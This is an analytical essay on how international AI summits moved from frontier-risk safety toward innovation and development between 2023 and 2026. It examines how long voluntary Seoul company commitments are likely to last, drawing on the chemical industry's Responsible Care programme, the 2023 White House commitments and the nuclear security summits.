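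Kraus found the same change at other meetings. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort to replace it at the next conference. Kraus also lists work that continued, including joint testing by several AI safety institutes, technical standards and the International AI Safety Report, but he considers such cases increasingly the exception.

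India chose "impact" as the theme of its summit and organized the agenda around seven pillars, including skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and trustworthy AI. The declaration's two mentions of security come from the trustworthy AI pillar. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House as the summit began, describes India as wanting to attract business and display models trained on Indian data. India also wanted to offer developing countries an alternative to the United States and China.

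India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a set of company promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, alongside global frontier companies. There are two commitments:

- **Usage data.** Under the title "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies are to share anonymized and aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that governments can make policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
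- **Evaluations.** According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from an association of privacy professionals, the second is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". It concerns how well AI performs for users in different parts of the world.

In Seoul, companies committed to deciding in advance which dangers would make them change course. The New Delhi commitments are about studying how people use the products and how well the products work for them. The new commitments did not cancel the earlier ones, but they gave companies something else to announce.

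The second commitment has merit as a promise. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) calls it the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy on language technology. It also continues an idea from Seoul, where ministers recognized the need for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. At New Delhi, that diversity went from being a condition on safety testing to being the purpose of the test.

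The United States, which had refused to sign at Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but its position had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to an AFP story in the Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Bologa plausibly attributes the declaration's wide support to its lack of firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

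### Whether Bletchley securitized AI

Governments can desecuritize only what somebody has securitized, and the text of the Bletchley Declaration supports the objection that nobody securitized AI there. It uses the word "security" only once, in "food security". The signatories, which included China, named no enemy and claimed no exceptional powers. They asked for evaluations, transparency and shared research, and favoured regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". In Corry's terms, they described conditions that could lead to harm and needed managing, rather than an attacker to repel.

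Some evidence suggests that the Bletchley summit did securitize AI. The signatories wrote of urgency and catastrophe, and the smaller session on testing took place without China. Pouget calls the whole American and British effort "securitization", and Guo and Zhang classify talk of existential AI risk as a securitizing move. But Pouget's main example is a reporting duty in American law, which did not come from the summit. A securitizing move also needs an audience that accepts emergency measures, and the governments at Bletchley accepted a research agenda.

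The objection therefore holds under the strict definition. The summits moved from precaution to promotion between 2023 and 2026, but this was desecuritization only in a looser sense. France came close to what Bourbeau and Vuori call pre-emptive desecuritization, because its officials rebutted a claim about extreme danger before other governments had based exceptional policy on it.

Denmark's COVID-19 measures depended on a legal classification, so the government had to decide openly to end them. The Bletchley and Seoul promises had no comparable legal basis, so governments could move away from them without repealing anything. People also manage risks indefinitely, so no official could credibly announce that the risk was over. This may be why the summit hosts changed the subject instead.

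### Deliberate steps and their forms

A desecuritization is deliberate if a named actor with authority states the aim and changes a document to match. The same test works for a move away from precaution. Hansen's four forms of desecuritization apply to the summits only by analogy, because the summits started from a risk rather than a security threat.

| Step | Stated aim | Changed document | Deliberate? | Nearest form |
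|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, 2024 | To pursue innovation and inclusivity together with safety | Summit title and declaration | No, the hosts only widened the agenda | None |
| French summit, 2024–25 | To move from "science fiction to reality" | Title, programme and statement | Yes | Stabilisation in the statement, silencing in the programme |
| Vance's speech, 2025 | To talk about opportunity instead of safety | American policy, including the AI Action Plan | Yes, for American policy | Replacement |
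| British refusal, 2025 | To give national security more weight | Name and work of the AI institute | Deliberate, but a move toward security | Replacement |
| G7 statement, 2025 | To promote prosperity | Joint statement and adoption road map | Probably | Replacement |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | To focus on impact and the needs of developing countries | Declaration and company commitments | Yes, though little was left to remove | Stabilisation or silencing |

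France is the clearest case of deliberate desecuritization among the hosts because it controlled the summit's programme. Leaving the companies' safety frameworks off that programme weakened the Seoul promises more than any wording in the summit statement did, because the summit was the deadline for those promises and the obvious place to check them.

Vance had no authority over the summit, but his aim is the best documented. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The change appeared in writing later in 2025, when the White House complained in the AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation.

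The G7 statement is harder to judge. The leaders agreed on a text whose stated aim was prosperity, but Kraus quotes none of them explaining why it left out safety. He thinks that foreign leaders may have been reluctant to push for policies that Trump's government disliked. If so, the omission could have been deliberate even though not all the leaders wanted it.

In each of the three cases of replacement, a different concern took the place of accidents and misuse: theft and infiltration by authoritarian states for Vance, national security for the British government, and the fear of falling behind for the G7. None of the six steps is a rearticulation, in which the parties solve the underlying problem. As the New Delhi summit began, Chatham House reported scientists' warnings that real-world evidence of severe AI risks was growing.

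At New Delhi, it is hard to tell stabilisation from silencing. The governments neither disowned the old promises nor mentioned them, which fits both. Alanoca and Okolo give some evidence for silencing. The organizers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on a day when the heads of large technology companies attended, and the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. But people could attend the summit without an invitation, and groups concerned with AI safety and ethics held increasingly formal events alongside it. Those who would complain about a broken promise were therefore still speaking, but outside the main programme.

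### Lost caution or a fairer agenda

Critics of the change, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh, argue that it left the world without a forum on the most advanced AI systems. In his account, the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on fairness, access and the sharing of benefits. Bletchley added a meeting about the most advanced systems, and took seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When France widened the agenda, the summits became another forum for the topics those bodies already covered. In Paris, he writes, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He fears a race in which the leading countries neglect safety because none of them wants to slow down.

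The critics disagree about the remedy. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it would be a mistake to try to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit, because a meeting about everything produces watered-down results. He prefers a separate process on security risks, which he expects Washington to accept more easily because it would cover only the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet would first try a summit with two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for opportunities, and create a new forum if that failed. Their precedent is the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where technical talks about civilian benefits drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a lasting forum during the Cold War.

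Kraus argues that if governments wait for a serious incident before they start, they may have to build international AI governance in a hurry. Agreements between countries with different interests can take years, AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and there is no reliable way to verify that a major power is keeping a promise about AI. He concedes that waiting has advantages. For example, a rule that requires a single round of tests before release could become obsolete if later models keep improving while in use.

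The favourable view of the change starts with the countries missing from Bletchley. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the declaration there, while the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi has twelve. Pouget observed in 2024 that many governments worried most about missing out on AI's opportunities, and for them a meeting about hypothetical future disasters had little to do with their own concerns. The commentary from eTrade for all calls the Paris summit "a leap forward" because it turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. The signatories at Paris called for avoiding market concentration, gave the UN a larger role and insisted that countries must own their AI strategies. On this view, the safety agenda had also suited the leading companies, which could afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals could not.

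In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it was good for the world that people did not see AI only as a race between the United States and China, and he credited India with rejecting that view most confidently. Chatham House expected the New Delhi summit to make little progress on governance because it was so crowded.

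Broader participation in a summit does not guarantee a fairer agenda. Alanoca and Okolo welcome the move away from a Western-centred agenda, but they think companies set much of the tone at New Delhi. They also think that questions of solidarity and societal impact, never central at earlier summits, had now dropped out entirely, and that the promise to democratize AI left little room for discussing who holds power over it.

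Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that poorer countries lose when safety leaves the agenda, because they have fewer resources to absorb a shock. A ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. They also point to the Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA, whose strong security helped persuade people to use it. Both cases involve ordinary cybersecurity, so they do not prove that testing frontier models for extreme dangers would help Kenya or Costa Rica, but they do undermine the assumption that caution is a luxury for rich countries.

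The summit texts suggest that governments did not have to choose between safety and development. The leaders at Seoul used "safety" at a higher rate than at Bletchley, and "development" at more than twice the rate. Ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those who described weapons risks and loss of oversight there. Nothing in these texts suggests that such countries had asked the others to stop talking about severe risks. France and the United States were the first to push the subject aside, and both had AI companies to promote.

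## What holds a voluntary commitment in place

The French organizers left the safety frameworks off the Paris programme, which removed the meeting where companies were supposed to account for their Seoul commitments. How much this mattered depends on what else held companies to each commitment. Some clauses call for a public document, while others concern decisions that only a company's own staff would see.

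### The Seoul commitments clause by clause

The text in AGORA opens by setting the French summit as the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and eight numbered clauses follow. It gives no other date for action.

Clauses I to V are about managing risk. Under clause I, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under clause II, they set the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give examples. Under clause III, they describe their safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Clause IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. It contains the strongest promise in the text, that the company will not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its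 risks below the threshold. Under clause V, companies keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The last three clauses cover accountability for the first five. Clause VI commits companies to follow those five and to assign people and sufficient resources to the work. Clause VII commits them to tell the public how they are doing this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Clause VIII commits them to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework.

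The companies kept considerable discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight clauses, and under clause IV the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under clause II, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, which might have provided an external standard. The shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul might have provided another, but the Paris statement did not mention them, so each company was left to measure itself against its own thresholds.

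| Promise | Who could notice a breach | What depended on the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the French summit | Anybody | The date, and the obvious occasion for asking |
| I. Assess risks | Company staff, and outside testers with access to the model | Little |
| II. Set thresholds | Anybody can see whether they exist; staff and testers can tell whether a model has crossed one | The shared thresholds that ministers had planned |
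| III. Describe safeguards | Anybody can read the plan; staff, testers and successful intruders learn whether it works | Little |
| IV. Don't develop or deploy above the threshold | Company staff | Little, because no summit had a way of checking |
| V. Keep investing | Company staff | A forum that could ask for figures |
| VI. Assign people and resources | Company staff | A forum that could ask for names and budgets |
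| VII. Be transparent | Anybody, if reports are missing; home governments, if details are | Regular public attention to the reports |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Anybody who reads the framework | An audience with a reason to look |

Clause IV, the promise with the most at stake, is therefore among the hardest for outsiders to check. The summits could not have checked it either, so their change of subject did less direct harm to it than to the clauses that could be checked just by asking.

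### Six supports for an unenforceable promise

Danger, an audience and checks sustain a promise made out of alarm. In practice, they take the form of six supports: a deadline, a named signatory, a monitor, a forum where signatories are asked about their progress, the risk of a damaged reputation, and the signatory's own interest in keeping the promise.

A deadline lets outsiders check on a particular day whether a commitment has been met. The Seoul deadline allowed only one such check. Naming the signatories lets outsiders hold a particular company responsible, which they cannot do when "industry" in general makes the pledge.

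Monitoring a voluntary commitment produces evidence, but it doesn't oblige the signatory to answer questions. Civil society groups, for example, tracked the Seoul promises but had no power to make a company reply. A forum gives signatories a reason to answer, because staying silent there would be awkward.

A breach damages a company's reputation only if somebody finds out and if customers, employees or officials care. Of the six things that hold a voluntary commitment in place, only the signatory's own interest works when nobody is watching, because a company will keep doing what benefits it whether or not it has promised to.

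Researchers disagree about how far such supports can replace penalties, and King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) sets out both positions. Many economists expect voluntary schemes to fail without penalties because poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection) and members may adopt a standard on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Other scholars think that members can improve one another's behaviour without explicit sanctions by shaming laggards, spreading new values and passing on useful methods.

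### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

King and Lenox used the American chemical industry to test the two positions. In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

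The codes specified what companies should work on but not what they should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

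King and Lenox had a good independent measure of results, because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. They used reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A facility's score was its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, and a facility improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

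Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than their peers. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 points a year on a measure whose yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.4. This small difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a test that can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

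The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1989 and by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

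Later studies with more data found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for which companies choose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods found a reduction.

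Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can bring lawsuits, while much of the harm from steady emissions falls on other people. King and Lenox make the related point that the chemical companies wanted to protect their shared reputation, which an association can do by working on public perception instead of on the pollution. Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the companies had formed their self-regulatory body. The programme could therefore benefit its members even if it did little for the people living near their plants.

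Responsible Care also looks weak compared with the self-regulation of American nuclear power, which researchers credit with reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own body, had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that voluntary schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it.

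The chemical industry's Responsible Care program made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that newer research suggested a positive effect, with participants now more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic chemicals.

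AI companies in 2024 resembled the chemical companies of 1990 more than the nuclear utilities. They competed hard with one another, they had promised to set their own goals, and no regulator backed the Seoul commitments. They did not even report annually to an industry association, as the chemical companies did.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The closest precedent for Seoul is a set of promises AI companies made to the American government ten months earlier. Seven companies signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content and publish what their models can and cannot do.

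The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments restated all eight White House commitments in the opening paragraphs, as "current best practices" that they would implement. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House version. Checking whether companies kept the White House commitments therefore also checks part of the Seoul commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made such a check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the original text, such as whether a company has an "insider threat detection program". Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The cut-off fell before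 the Paris summit and Donald Trump's return to office, so the scores show how well companies kept such promises while the safety framing was still in place.

The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The researchers give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because just five companies scored any points and none got more than two out of three.

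A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The researchers respond that at least one company had publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

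Companies did best on the indicators where keeping the promise served their business. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which had staff who could receive it. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

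The scores cannot show that the commitments changed anybody's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of the score measures what companies would have done anyway, and those practices are also the most likely to survive a change of political mood.

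The White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, and Wang and colleagues consider this the commitments' main design flaw. Companies reported on their own compliance instead, some of them generously. Salesforce, for example, counted toward its commitments a reward scheme for people who report security flaws, but did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role and require regular public reports.

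### Why public bodies outlast the alarm

Alarmed governments often create offices as well as collecting promises, and the offices have tended to last longer. The classic explanation is the "issue-attention cycle" in American public opinion, which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realize what they would have to give up to solve it, lose interest, and turn to something newer. In the last stage, the problem gets public attention only occasionally, but the institutions and programmes that governments created at the height of the alarm "almost always persist".

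Downs based his issue-attention cycle on observation rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it against 2,071 changes in the organization of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, recording each time the government created, replaced or abolished a body. Activity did rise and fall in cycles. In five policy areas, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that an issue never quite returns to its earlier obscurity.

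However, after a wave of new offices, the government typically replaced or merged them. In commerce, such replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also explain that abolishing a body outright is difficult because its employees want to keep their jobs, its clients want to keep their benefits, and people already accept its subject as the government's business. They caution that an office can change its work without changing its name, and the reverse.

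In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the plan for a book on eight American policy issues, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) argue that interest groups and friendly officials build institutions during periods of enthusiasm or concern. Those institutions can last for decades, but they can also collapse quickly once people come to see the subject differently. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be almost free. Within twenty years they thought it was dangerous, and that change broke up an arrangement that had seemed secure.

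The AI summits fit this second account better. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, governments went from presenting AI as a source of danger to presenting it as a source of growth, and public attention did not fade as it would in Downs's cycle. This shift ran in the opposite direction from the nuclear case, but it has the same implication for institutions. An office created to guard against a danger can survive years of neglect more easily than a change in how governments officially view its subject.

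A company's promise has fewer defenders than a public office because it has no clients or budget of its own, and no employees whose jobs depend on it unless the company has hired some. Clause VI therefore matters more than its dull wording suggests, since a company that has set up a team to run its safety framework has people inside who will object when somebody proposes to drop it.

### Which clauses should survive a change of framing

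These findings allow predictions about the Seoul clauses, on the assumption that no law takes them over.

The frameworks that companies published on time should mostly survive, because keeping a document on a website takes little effort and withdrawing it invites questions. But companies that missed the Paris deadline face no later deadline that would push them to publish.

Risk assessment under clause I will probably split, as the handling of accidents and pollution did in the chemical industry. Companies will keep testing for faults that would embarrass them or drive customers away. They have less reason to test for harms that would fall mainly on strangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, so those tests are more likely to shrink or to come after release. The clause III promise to secure model weights will probably hold up best of the substantive promises, because the company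 itself loses if a model is stolen, though outsiders will find it hard to confirm that the weights are secure.

Companies will probably keep their written thresholds under clause II but loosen them. They may revise their approaches if they explain why, so they can weaken a threshold without breaking the commitment, though anyone who compares two versions of a framework can see the change.

Clause VII promises both public transparency and fuller information for home governments. Companies will continue to report what their models can do because the reports also serve as advertising. Sharing fuller information with a home government depends on whether that government still has an office that wants it, so this sharing will probably last as long as the safety institutes do and change with their interests.

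Clauses V, VI and VIII are weaker. Spending and staffing can fall without any public record. Anybody can check whether a company explains the role of outsiders, but few people have a reason to do so once nobody asks about it at a forum. These promises will probably lapse quietly, perhaps when a company next rewrites its framework.

Clause IV is the least likely to last, even though the summits never enforced it. It requires no sacrifice until a model crosses a threshold, and then the company must give up the product while its competitors carry on. The company could break the promise in secret, but it would be safer to rewrite the framework beforehand, for instance to make the promise conditional on what rivals do. The first sign of weakening would then be a change in the framework's wording rather than a dangerous release.

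## Nuclear security pledges after the summits ended in 2016

The chemical industry's association kept Responsible Care going for decades, so its members always had somebody to report to. Governments that made pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits lost this when the summits ended. Leaders of about 50 countries met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and then ended the series. These meetings are the closest precedent for the AI summits, and ten years have passed in which to see what became of the pledges.

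President Barack Obama started the nuclear security summits. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, quoted by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, he called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security". He wanted governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Unlike the governments at the Bletchley AI summit, which named no enemy, Obama used threat language in the strict sense. The enemy was identifiable because al-Qaeda's religious leaders had told followers to develop nuclear weapons.

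Much of the evidence on what happened after the summits comes from Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for them and reviewed the results in 2018, 2025 and 2026. She has a stake in the summits' reputation and campaigns for more attention to nuclear security, so her figures are more reliable than her assessments.

### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a consensus communiqué that encouraged governments, with many caveats, to take steps like ratifying treaties. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, the summits covered only civil material, not military stocks. Governments made their specific promises in separate national pledges, which the organizers called "house gifts". A government might promise to return weapons-usable uranium to its supplier or to train guards. From 2012, groups of governments also made joint pledges,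 called "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and insider threats.

Few of these pledges were spontaneous. Holgate recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, an article published ten years after the last summit, that American embassies and senior officials often secured them in advance by offering technical help or political encouragement.

Governments reported on their own progress, usually at the next summit, and outsiders tried to check it. Before the 2012 summit, the US-Korea Institute (2012) published an overview of what countries had done about their 2010 pledges. The overview was incomplete because most countries had not published the national statements that might have contained further promises. Rohlfing (2014), speaking for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organization, complained that nuclear security had no common international standards, no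 proper overseer and no mechanism for holding countries accountable.

The pledges depended heavily on having another summit scheduled. In a document archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House acknowledged that the summits alone had not produced all the pledges, but argued that many would not have happened without the "forcing effect" of a meeting of leaders.

The White House (2016) counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits and nearly 90 more from the last. It reported that governments had implemented over three-quarters of the first group. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments over the whole series, an average of 18 per country. The two counts use different rules. For example, the White House excluded the group pledges of 2016. The implementation rate comes from the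 US government, which started the series, and covers a period when leaders still expected to meet again.

### Material that left for good

The pledges that lasted best were those that governments could complete. A country that has shipped its highly enriched uranium abroad would have to acquire more to break its pledge, so it doesn't need a forum to hold it to that pledge.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 to 22. The higher figure is a historical peak, so the summits did not cause the whole fall. NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries on how well they protect such material, gives a better starting point. Its first edition ranked 32 countries, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). Two years later the number was 25. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI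 Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) lists the seven that had eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam.

Countries have not taken back the material they gave up, but the number of holders has hardly changed since the summits ended. NTI (2020) counted 22 countries with a kilogram or more of weapons-usable nuclear material, and Holgate gives the same number in 2026. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) writes that removals stalled after major efforts by Japan and Norway because the remaining holders of civilian uranium are unwilling or unable to give it up.

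All new research reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, and this practice spread without a binding commitment. Efforts to limit plutonium have been less successful. Production has risen significantly in France, and interest in reprocessing spent fuel has revived in the United States.

### What joined, what slowed and what stopped

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued eleven of the group pledges as numbered documents called Information Circulars (INFCIRCs), which countries outside the summits could also join. Governments also promised to ratify two treaties. One is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, whose 2005 amendment extended it from material in international transport to material in storage and use. The other requires its members to criminalize acts of nuclear terrorism.

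The table combines counts by Kutchesfahani and colleagues for the summit years and 2018, by Holgate for 2025 and by NTI for 2026.

| Pledge or body | During the summits | Afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended convention on physical protection | Ratifications rose about fivefold from 2009, to 101 | 116 by July 2018; five more in the two years before June 2025; 47 countries still outside in 2026 | Moved into law, then slowed |
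| Nuclear terrorism convention | Dozens of new members | Five more in the two years before June 2025 | Moved into law, then slowed |
| INFCIRC/869, on putting IAEA guidance into national rules | China and India joined in 2016, among 36 countries in all | No new members in the five years before June 2025 | Persisted, without growing |
| INFCIRC/908, on insider threats | Began as a gift basket | The only one of the eleven still gaining members | Persisted |
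| Nuclear Security Contact Group, for the officials who had prepared the summits | Founded as the series ended | "Moribund" by June 2025 | Lapsed |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | A forum older than the summits, which grew to 89 members | Paused after Russia invaded Ukraine; 63 countries in NTI's index belong to its successor | Moved, with fewer members |
| Pledges by the nuclear industry | Made at parallel industry summits | "Appear forgotten" | Lapsed |

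Ratification slowed gradually. The amended convention gained about 15 members in the two years after the last summit, probably because parliaments were finishing what leaders had promised. The rate later fell to two or three a year.

INFCIRC/869 was the most ambitious of the circulars because its members promised to write the IAEA's voluntary guidance into their own regulations. Joining a circular was easy. For example, the IAEA (2018) recorded a single communication from Malaysia that concerned the contact group's principles and at least seven other summit statements.

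Membership is therefore weak evidence that a country is doing what it promised. INFCIRC/912, on civilian highly enriched uranium, includes a standard form for members to report their stocks. According to Hiroshima for Peace, which publishes the Hiroshima Report survey, 21 countries take part. Of the six participants in the survey that hold such uranium, only Australia and Norway have filed the form.

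Moving a pledge into a treaty did not guarantee better reporting. The convention requires members to tell the IAEA about the laws that implement it, but Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador writing for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, found that only a small portion had done so. The convention also has no enforcement mechanism. However, its amendment required a review conference, which governments could not drop as easily as a summit. Members held the conference in 2022, and the next is due in 2027.

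### The handover to existing organizations

Leaders at the last summit also agreed on five action plans, one each for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. The plans were meant to continue the summit agenda through ordinary diplomacy. Holgate judged in 2025 that they had not lasted as well as hoped. The Global Partnership had turned to chemical and biological threats, a shift much like what Hansen calls replacement.

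The IAEA did most to continue the work, by holding ministerial conferences on nuclear security. American officials hoped that governments would bring new pledges to these meetings as they had to the summits, but the first conference after the summits ended, in December 2016, largely disappointed them. By Holgate's account, the countries that repeated old arguments about funding, military material and disarmament were the ones most active at the summits, although many people had expected trouble from countries that had not attended. The leaders' agreement at the summits had therefore not bound their own diplomats.

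Fewer ministers attended the 2024 conference, and delegations could not agree on a final statement. They did agree on two new joint statements, including one on how nuclear security can help countries benefit from nuclear energy. Governments could still agree on security when they linked it to a commercial opportunity.

The IAEA's ability to help has also shrunk. It sends teams of foreign experts to review a country's protection of nuclear sites, and more than two dozen countries requested or received such visits during the summit years. It carried out five or six visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic and three in 2024. Its nuclear security work depends mostly on voluntary contributions, which have fallen and come from fewer donors. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, this is hard to reverse because the only sign of good security is an absence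 of incidents, which makes it difficult to keep politicians interested.

### Scores in the Nuclear Security Index

NTI's index allows a rough check on whether protection itself got worse. The median score of countries holding weapons-usable material did not fall in any edition through 2020, but it dropped 2.5 points in the 2023 edition. NTI also found that eight countries had enlarged their stocks over three years: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

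In the same edition, however, countries in the Global South without such material gained 3.5 points, their largest gain since the summits, according to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*.

NTI (2026) found that nuclear security had deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. The American score fell further than any country's had between two editions of the index, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, had become less independent. NTI also identified 12 countries that were still improving their own security and helping others.

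During the summit years, 29 countries promised adequate cybersecurity at nuclear facilities. *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (NTI, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material require a cybersecurity assessment every year. This does not prove that 17 countries broke their pledge, because an annual assessment is a stricter test than "adequate", and the pledge was too vague to show what would count as keeping it. Only 26 of the 50 require employees to report suspicious behaviour, although insider threats are the subject of the one circular that still attracts members.

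NTI scores countries on public information, so a government that stops publishing reports may lose points without weakening its security. In the 2023 edition of NTI's index, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their progress in the previous two years. Reporting scores had fallen for 16 countries and risen for five. The summits had given governments a regular occasion to report, and many seem to have stopped reporting regularly without them.

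### Russia and other causes

The end of the summits is only one possible explanation for the decline. Russia withdrew before the series ended, staying away from the 2016 summit. In 2018 Holgate listed several reasons for disappointment, including Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy, resentment of the summits' exclusive guest list, and the lack of progress on disarmament.

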